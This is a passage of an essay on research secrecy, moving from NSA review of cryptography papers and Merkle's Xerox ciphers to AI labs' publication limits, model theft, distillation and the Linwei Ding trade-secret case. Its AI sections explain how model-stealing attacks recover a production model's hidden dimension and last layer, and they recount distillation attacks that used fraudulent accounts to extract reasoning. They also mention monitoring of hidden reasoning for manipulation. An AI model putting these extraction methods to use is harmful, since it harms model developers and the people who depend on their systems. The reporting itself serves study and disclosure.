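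Pierce also described earlier American experiments with voluntary censorship. The government's program for the press during the First World War largely failed because publications that had not joined printed the restricted information. The Commerce Department had little success in 1954 when it asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad. In the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. Like the wartime code, the NSA's request covered one small subject, but the NSA did not list what to leave out, and the country was not at war.

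Wallerstein's three reasons for doubting that the arrangement would suit other sciences also help explain why it worked in cryptography. The field was small, so the NSA could reach nearly everyone through a few societies and would have had about two papers a week to read if every author had taken part. Its staff knew the subject well enough to return a manuscript before a journal was ready to print it. Problem papers were rare, so most authors who submitted their work got it back unchanged and had little reason to stop submitting. Their goodwill would probably not have lasted long if the NSA had objected to half the papers.

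It is harder to judge whether the system discouraged people from entering the field. Landau found that the NSF was receiving 10 percent more cryptography proposals than before, the same growth as in the rest of theoretical computer science, but thought two years was too short a time to draw conclusions.

### The 1982 panel and NSDD-189

The National Academies panel that received Wallerstein's paper was studying the larger problem of American technology reaching the Soviet Union. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel. It reported in September 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but only a small part of it through universities and open scientific exchange. It recommended that the government leave most university research unrestricted and classify the small amount that clearly required secrecy.

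The panel saw a narrow grey area of sensitive but unclassified work between the two. For this work, it proposed that researchers on government contracts send manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The proposal combined the time limit in Adleman's grant with the freedom to refuse that the Study Group had given authors.

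On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made openness the general rule for federally funded fundamental research. If national security requires control over such research, agencies are to control it by classifying it. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows it. That exception preserved the laws on arms exports and invention secrecy. Researchers could also still show papers to the NSA voluntarily.

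A directive like NSDD-189 remains in effect until a president withdraws or replaces it. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it was still government policy, and the Defense Department repeated the directive's terms to its research offices in 2010.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results their owners ordinarily restrict. A university mathematician with a federal grant can therefore cite the directive against an official who wants to hold back an unclassified paper. A company can't cite it to protect research that it funds and normally keeps private, although it may need less protection because officials have fewer ways to make demands of it.

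### Ralph Merkle's ciphers at Xerox

As a student, Ralph Merkle had let Hellman present his work at Cornell. By 1989 he was designing ciphers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Xerox, rather than a university, decided what he could publish.

Merkle's draft paper *A Software Encryption Function* (1989) presented a cipher designed to run fast on ordinary computers. The designers of the federal standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had assumed in the 1970s that it would run on special chips. Merkle estimated that DES in software was 5 to 10 times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His own cipher encrypted 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation, which made encryption practical for people without special equipment.

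Merkle named his main cipher Khufu, after the pharaoh. It encrypts 64 bits at a time, in two halves. The program mixes some of the key into both halves, then runs a series of rounds. In each round, it uses the last eight bits of the left half to choose one of 256 entries in a table, and combines that entry with the right half. It then rotates the left half, so that different bits will choose an entry later, and swaps the two halves. Within eight rounds, changing any one bit of the message changes which table entry is chosen, and the effects spread from there. The program generates the tables from the user's key, so an attacker does not know their contents, and it switches to a new table every eight rounds. Merkle reported that several attacks could break an eight-round version. He tentatively suggested 16 rounds for commercial use and 32 where security mattered more.

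Ciphers of this type depend heavily on such tables, which cryptographers call S-boxes. The designers of DES had never disclosed how they chose theirs, and some users suspected that the tables hid a weakness. Merkle proposed choosing tables by a public procedure that anyone could check. According to Markoff, the NSA had restricted publication of information about S-boxes in DES, so this part of the paper dealt with a subject the agency already considered sensitive.

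Xerox gave the paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a computer program. Merkle had also sent the draft to several colleagues for comment, with the company's permission. Xerox then decided not to let him submit it to a journal. One reviewer was unhappy with the decision and passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco.

On 13 July 1989 Gilmore posted the text to sci.crypt, a discussion group on the Usenet network, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. In his accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) repeated a story that a division of Xerox sold a great deal to the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere if the paper appeared.

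The people involved gave different accounts of what the NSA had done. Merkle replied on the same network later that day that the NSA had never suggested Xerox would suffer if it published. He said that the decision was Xerox's to make and that he fully supported it. Xerox executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published. But William Spencer, the company's vice president for research, insisted that this was a business decision and that NSA pressure had played no part in it. Beck, the NSA spokeswoman, said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.

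The claim that Xerox withheld the paper at the NSA's request therefore rests on what Xerox told a reporter, which the NSA did not confirm. The threat is much more doubtful, because Gilmore heard about it second-hand and both Merkle and Xerox denied it. Merkle was still a Xerox employee, however, and may not have felt free to contradict the company. Xerox's statements are consistent with each other if the NSA expressed a preference and the company saw no advantage in refusing. Doug Gwyn, a participant in the online discussion, remarked that companies sometimes anticipate government displeasure that nobody has expressed.

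Xerox had more to lose than a professor would. If Gilmore's information about its sales was right, the NSA was an important customer. Xerox also wanted an export licence, and the NSA advised the officials who granted licences for cryptography. The Office of Technology Assessment's report for Congress, *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), describes other ways the agency had become important to the industry. Since 1984 the NSA had been responsible for protecting unclassified information in government computers. In 1986 it announced that it would stop certifying DES products for government use and would instead supply its own secret designs to American companies.

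Xerox may also have had something to gain from cooperating. Two weeks before the leak, Gilmore (1989), in *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*, passed on a rumour that Xerox wanted Snefru, another of Merkle's inventions, to be widely used and was waiting for permission to export it. Snefru computes a short fingerprint of a document so that a reader can detect any alteration. It authenticates messages but does not hide them, and the NSA was reportedly about to relax its rules for products of that kind. If so, Xerox had little to lose by giving up a paper on encryption while it waited for approval of the product it wanted to promote.

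A professor in Merkle's position could have built a career on the paper and would have had nothing to sell to the NSA. At Xerox, the company decided whether to publish, but the benefit of publication would have gone largely to Merkle's reputation. A company can have good commercial reasons to please an agency that has no legal power over its research.

Those reasons applied only to Xerox. Gilmore pointed out that he sold nothing to the NSA. The government had neither paid for the research nor classified it, and he knew of no law that allowed officials to suppress it. He also took care to qualify for the export rules' exemption for published information. He offered printed copies to anyone who sent $10, then posted the full text about 20 minutes later with a notice citing the exemption. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges.

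Xerox had a better claim against Gilmore than the government did. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who joined the discussion, noted that the company probably owned the copyright because Merkle had written the paper as part of his job. A trade secret claim would have been harder to make if, as Gilmore said, Xerox had handed out the draft for months without conditions. The company told Markoff that it would not sue. Merkle asked people to stop distributing the paper, but another user posted it again on 14 August.

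Some computer scientists thought Gilmore had behaved badly regardless of what the NSA had done. Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, was dismayed that the discussion focused on the NSA and ignored the harm to Merkle. Bellovin objected that researchers do not normally pass on colleagues' drafts, and that Gilmore had gone against the explicit wishes of Merkle's employer.

The leak began after Merkle asked other people to try to break the ciphers in his draft. Designers usually do this because they cannot prove that a new cipher is secure. In the paper, Merkle advised anyone thinking of using his ciphers to wait a year or two after publication so that other cryptographers could examine them. Xerox could not offer customers a cipher that outsiders had tested and also keep the design to a few trusted people indefinitely.

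Xerox soon released much of the work itself. By November 1989 anyone could download the source code for a revised version of Snefru. Merkle presented Khufu and its companion cipher, Khafre, at the field's main American conference in 1990. In March 1991 the Patent Office granted Xerox a patent on both ciphers, which put their full design in the public record.

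## What frontier AI companies withhold, and how it gets out

Xerox withheld one paper and released most of the work within two years. The leading AI companies have standing practices that limit what their researchers publish, largely for commercial reasons. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind started in London as a research laboratory, and Google bought it in 2014. Academics went there to do open-ended science and publish it. DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. In 2017, other Google researchers had published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, including OpenAI's. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, and the combined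 laboratory increasingly organised its work around Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it much harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Some papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says three former scientists described DeepMind as reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

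DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included work on vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems, which DeepMind held back to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that some of this research was about weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Only part of this withholding is ordinary trade secrecy. A new training method is worth money to Google while its rivals lack it. A test on which Gemini does badly wouldn't help a rival build anything, so the main reason to suppress it is to protect Google's reputation. A paper on a flaw in OpenAI's model might have helped OpenAI fix it.

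DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It did not deny that the rules had changed. One researcher told the *Financial Times*, in a remark repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily. Her example is less certain, because the reported embargo applied to generative AI, and releasing AlphaFold did not reveal how to build a chatbot.

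An employer has far more control over a paper than the NSA had under its voluntary system. A DeepMind scientist needs the company's approval to publish, and the six-month embargo is three times as long as the waiting period in Leonard Adleman's grant. The NSA also disclosed roughly how often it objected, but the accounts of DeepMind's rules don't include a count of the papers it has delayed or stopped.

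Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google in March 2025 after seven years because he objected to its restrictions on publishing. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) argues that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default and says that DeepMind's leaders did not share that view. Carlini wrote that approval had become considerably harder to get over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He kept the details of his complaints private, so readers cannot judge DeepMind's reasons in any particular case. But his account confirms that the restrictions extended to security research and began well before the newspaper report.

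There is little sign that DeepMind has since relaxed its rules. In a January 2026 interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), its co-founder Demis Hassabis said that commercial pressure prevented the company from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described the review process and the embargo in August 2026 without mentioning any easing. That month, Hassabis handed day-to-day control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer.

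A separate dispute, over employment contracts, became public in November 2026. Many DeepMind staff in London had signed non-disparagement clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported Google's reply that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts. The clauses restrict criticism and do little to protect technical methods, but they could keep the public from hearing about harms that staff have seen.

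### The GPT-4 report and hidden reasoning

Two years before the report on DeepMind, OpenAI had restricted what it published. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mix of text it was trained on. In March 2023, the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and amount of computing used, how the dataset was built and how the model was trained. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

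OpenAI next withheld part of a model's output. In September 2024 it released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but users saw only a summary of that reasoning. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. This required letting the model write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train it to make them suitable for users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Rivals could have trained their own models on the full reasoning.

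Competition can also push a company towards disclosure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users its full working. The following month, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its own models' reasoning.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best attempt to measure what AI companies withhold is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which a company discloses enough. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing and training methods; 30 cover the model itself and its evaluation; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The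 researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The companies closest to the frontier scored much lower.

| Company | Model assessed | Score out of 100 | Change from 2024 |
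|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | not scored in 2024 |

The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder. Companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30 percent of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

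Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers much more than trade secrets. Several indicators cover things a company could disclose without helping a rival build anything, such as how much data workers earn or how many people use a product. The indicators on basic model information, which include size and architecture, are closer to what the GPT-4 report left out. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero on that group.

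### What the companies still publish

Safety research is the main exception. When Carlini moved to Anthropic, he described its policy as he understood it. The company considers training the best models and designing products important, but it does not count this work as research and does not publish it. It does publish safety research, because it believes safety should not give one company an advantage over another. Carlini acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. The index provides some evidence of a similar pattern across the industry. Companies tend to disclose their risk evaluations even when they say little about training, but they often leave out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

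Companies also publish their models' discoveries in mathematics. *Live Science* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Readers can check a proof without knowing how the company trained the model that found it, so the company gains prestige while revealing almost nothing that a competitor could use.

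Late in 2026 the companies also released some figures about training. On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of how well successive base models predict text they have not seen. The evaluation group METR calculated from these data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and suggested using this measure for those limits.

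Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He gave Anthropic's results on the same measure and disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. He also argued that companies could easily game the measure.

These figures were useful to both companies in a debate about slowing AI down. Outsiders can learn from them how fast the models are improving, but not how to achieve the same improvement. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If so, much of what these companies have to protect is algorithmic insight, which is harder to secure than weights.

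### Staff who change employer

An engineer who helped train a frontier model knows which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which failed. People with this knowledge often move between companies. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it was hiring only two. Zeki relied on public information, so it probably missed some people. Senior departures are easier to confirm. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-invented the Transformer, moved to OpenAI. Within a day, the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic.

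Secrecy may have led some people to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the losses coincided with the tighter publication rules. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan also gave other reasons, including large cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. The data cannot separate these causes. Any researcher who leaves for a rival over a blocked paper takes knowledge of its contents with them.

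Employers try to slow the spread of knowledge through departing staff. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using noncompete agreements to keep some British staff from working for a competitor for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. After a year, much of what they knew would be out of date.

People at leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy hardly affects progress, because staff change companies so quickly that the companies might as well publish. Hassabis disagreed and listed the retreat from open research among the things slowing AI down. Both may be right, depending on who is trying to learn. Staff who change jobs carry ideas among the few companies that can afford their salaries, but university groups and small start-ups learn much less this way and lose the most when a company stops publishing.

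### Theft

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. Cade Metz reported the breach in the *New York Times* in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

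The breach exposed insights written down in conversation, but apparently not the weights. The public learned of it more than a year later, through a journalist, which suggests why nobody can say how common such thefts are. US prosecutors have taken one case to trial, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

Weights can leak without a break-in, because a company that shares them with many people has to rely on every recipient to keep them private. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum, where anyone could download them.

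### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers, so that the second model acquires some of the first's abilities. A company cannot entirely prevent this while it sells access to its model, because customers pay for the answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, shows how well the technique works. The company trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. It also tested two ways of improving one mid-sized open model from Alibaba. When DeepSeek trained the model to reason by trial and error, the process that had made R1 good, it solved 47 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When the same model learned from R1's answers instead, it solved 72.6 percent.

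In that experiment, DeepSeek owned both the method and the teacher model. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 was not trained on OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model was trained on web pages that probably included text generated by other companies' AI.

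Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In some exchanges, the user gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces training material similar to the reasoning that companies hide. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic identified the companies, and Anthropic competes with them. The reported number of queries is large enough for a company selling access to its model to notice.

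Developers can give a student model abilities this way without learning how the teacher was made. They may have to repeat the copying whenever a better model appears, unless they can also develop their own methods.

### Inference from a product's behaviour

People can work out some facts about a model's design from its answers, as Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Carlini was still at DeepMind when they wrote it.

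A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by scoring every item in its vocabulary. To get the scores, the model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a large table. There may be 50,000 or more scores, but because they all come from d numbers, they can vary in only d independent ways. An outsider who collects the scores for more than d different prompts can count these ways to find d, the model's hidden dimension. The outsider can also recover the table from the same scores, up to a change of coordinates.

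The researchers extracted this last layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees. The models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The researchers also found the hidden dimension of the more advanced GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish it. They warned the affected companies in advance, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The method extracts only a model's last layer, a small part of the whole, and reveals nothing about how the model was trained.

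Competitors can also learn from the fact that a product works. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's reasoning but announced that performance improved with more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and with more time to think. Other companies then knew that investing in this approach was likely to pay off, though they still had to work out how to do it.

### Rivals who publish

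DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first public version of o1, and it published both the weights and an account of the method. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward r, based mainly on whether the final result is correct. Training then compares every answer with the rest of its group, using the quantity

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

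Answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In an early version called R1-Zero, this process produced longer and more careful reasoning without anyone writing examples of it. The report also described two failed approaches, so readers could avoid repeating some expensive experiments.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is good evidence that OpenAI's secrecy on the subject lasted months.

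DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. Publishing also helps a company with less money and fewer customers attract researchers and users. But a company that is behind does not always publish more. DeepMind tightened its publication rules while investors were pressing Google to catch up with OpenAI.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download their models, yet they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index, below Google and OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models most often withhold training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full recipe for its training data. People can run or modify these models but can't rebuild them from scratch using what the developers have published.

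### How far behind the open models are

The routes above work together, and one can rarely tell which of them gave a company a particular ability. The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the combined effect of these routes and of what open developers work out for themselves.

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best open models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. It used METR's tests, which rate a model by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)). The research group Epoch AI found a similar average gap of four months using a broader set of benchmarks.

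A more recent estimate is shorter. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The gap is wider in at least one dangerous field, cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, including the ones that found the withheld weaknesses in cryptography. The best laboratories' full lead is therefore longer than the published gap, by an amount that outsiders do not know.

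An open developer may match a closed company's result by a different method, or by copying answers, and never learn how the company did it, so the gap in ability doesn't measure how long a secret lasts. Even so, DeepMind's six-month embargo is longer than the general gap in any of these estimates. By the time a paper comes out, people outside the leading companies may well have a model as good as the one it describes.

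Google's record gives little reason to think that publication rules decide who leads. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025. By August 2026, with the rules presumably still in force, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had fallen behind the best American models and even some open Chinese ones. Google was competitive again that autumn, after releasing Gemini 4.

### Does company secrecy make government restriction redundant?

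The argument that government restriction would be redundant is strongest for training methods. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already withhold them and have better reasons than any official to keep them secret.

Companies decide what to withhold based on its commercial value, though, rather than its danger. DeepMind held back papers that made Gemini look bad, even though the papers posed no danger to the public and might have helped people use the model more safely. Companies that compete by giving models away release all of a model's abilities together, including any that are useful for breaking into computers. Publishing was the commercial choice for one major American laboratory, which Mozilla's report noted had recently gone back to releasing weights. The report also noted that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

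Companies also need secrecy for less time than governments do. A company benefits from hiding a method until its rivals catch up, which may take a few months. After that, it may gain more from publishing the work and taking the credit. A government may need to keep a secret for decades, because a published weakness could harm the NSA's codes at any time while they are in use.

A company can also decide to reveal what it had withheld whenever the market changes, as OpenAI did when it showed users more of its models' reasoning. An official who relies on company secrecy has no say in that decision and may learn of it only when the public does.

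## Trade secret law at work: the prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains large AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied internal documents about those data centres to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones, and sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

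### What Ding took and how Google found out

The stolen secrets concerned the hardware and software used to produce AI models. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists details of Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for AI, and of its systems built on graphics processors. Ding also took information about the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and about a Google-designed network card for fast communication between machines. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the blueprints were for chips meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. The charges did not include any model weights.

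As an employee, Ding had access to these documents, but Google's software logged certain transfers of data from its network. He pasted text and diagrams into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to his own cloud account. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued this bypassed the monitoring.

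Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them were trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office's figure of more than 2,000 pages presumably refers only to those 105 documents.

While he was copying Google's documents, Ding was also looking for work in China. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young company there, and in 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. At the end of the trial, prosecutors told the jury that he had uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends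 With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Google learned about the company in late 2023, after Ding gave a public presentation to investors in China. By then he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices so he would seem to be at work. Prosecutors said he had also lied to an investigator about having Google documents on his computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google locked him out of its network and, as The Wire China reports, went to the FBI within days. Agents broke down his front door on 6 January 2024.

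Ding had been copying files for about a year and a half when Google found out, because he was trying to raise money. Someone who took the same files for a buyer that wanted no publicity might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Proving that the documents were trade secrets

Prosecutors had to show that the documents were valuable because other people did not have them. Their experts testified that the files would let a competitor skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. Ding's lawyers replied that Google had already described some of the technology in published patents. They compared each document to one piece of a puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent building the system.

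The patent argument works only for what the patents contain, because details a company leaves out of a published design can still be secret. The puzzle argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rival with billions to spend would gain a great deal from knowing which designs had worked.

The harder question was whether Google had taken reasonable measures to protect the documents. The Justice Department's original *Indictment*, of March 2024, described guards, cameras, badge readers, floors restricted to some employees, escorts for visitors and software that logged data transfers. The defence pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. Google had marked a picture of a cartoon "Confidential" but had put no confidentiality notice on some of the documents.

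The jury had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets. It deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, which covered seven categories of trade secrets. Juries do not give reasons and their verdicts do not bind other courts, so the case does not establish how careless a company can be before it loses legal protection. The result suggests that a large company can give many employees access to a secret without losing it. AI companies need to share secrets this widely because their engineers have to read about a method to use it.

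Trade secret law protects companies that make a sensible effort to guard their commercial interests, so a "reasonable" measure need not be able to stop a foreign intelligence service. Google's effort was enough for a conviction even though it had failed to stop Ding.

The owner must also show that the person obtained, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully. In civil cases, "improper means" of acquiring a secret include misrepresentation as well as theft. The criminal law covers copying without authorisation, so Ding's permission to read the files did not let him take them home. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, but that was no defence to theft if he copied them intending to benefit himself and knowing that Google would be harmed. On 29 June 2026 Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer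 Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

### Two federal crimes and a civil claim

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of secret. Google could also have sued him under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets trade secret owners bring their own cases in federal court.

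| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Defend Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | The owner |
| Required state of mind | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner will be harmed | Intent or knowledge that the act will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent of one | Knowledge, or reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly |
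| Most an individual faces | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count | Damages, up to twice as much again for wilful and malicious conduct, and a court order |

In a civil suit, the owner only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. It can ask the court to make a former employee return files or stop using a method. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property to stop a secret from spreading, without warning the person who holds the property. Damages can cover the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. These remedies don't help much once many people know the secret.

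### Why the espionage convictions failed

Most of the government's evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state dated from late 2023, when he applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

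At trial, however, the prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023. Chhabria could not see how plans from September or October proved what Ding had intended in the spring. The prosecutors answered that Ding had continued the same crime in December, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria told them they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences.

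On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence.

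The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that the remaining case was one of serious but ordinary theft. That describes the law correctly, but the possible harm to the United States was the same, because a Chinese start-up could pass Google's designs to a state laboratory whatever its founder had first intended. A prosecutor seeking the heavier penalty for espionage has to prove what the thief had in mind, and a thief who hopes to get rich may not yet have decided where the money will come from.

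Economic espionage is difficult to prosecute for other reasons too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. The government had faced a long fight, partly because the companies argued that they were immune from prosecution as part of a foreign state.

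### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

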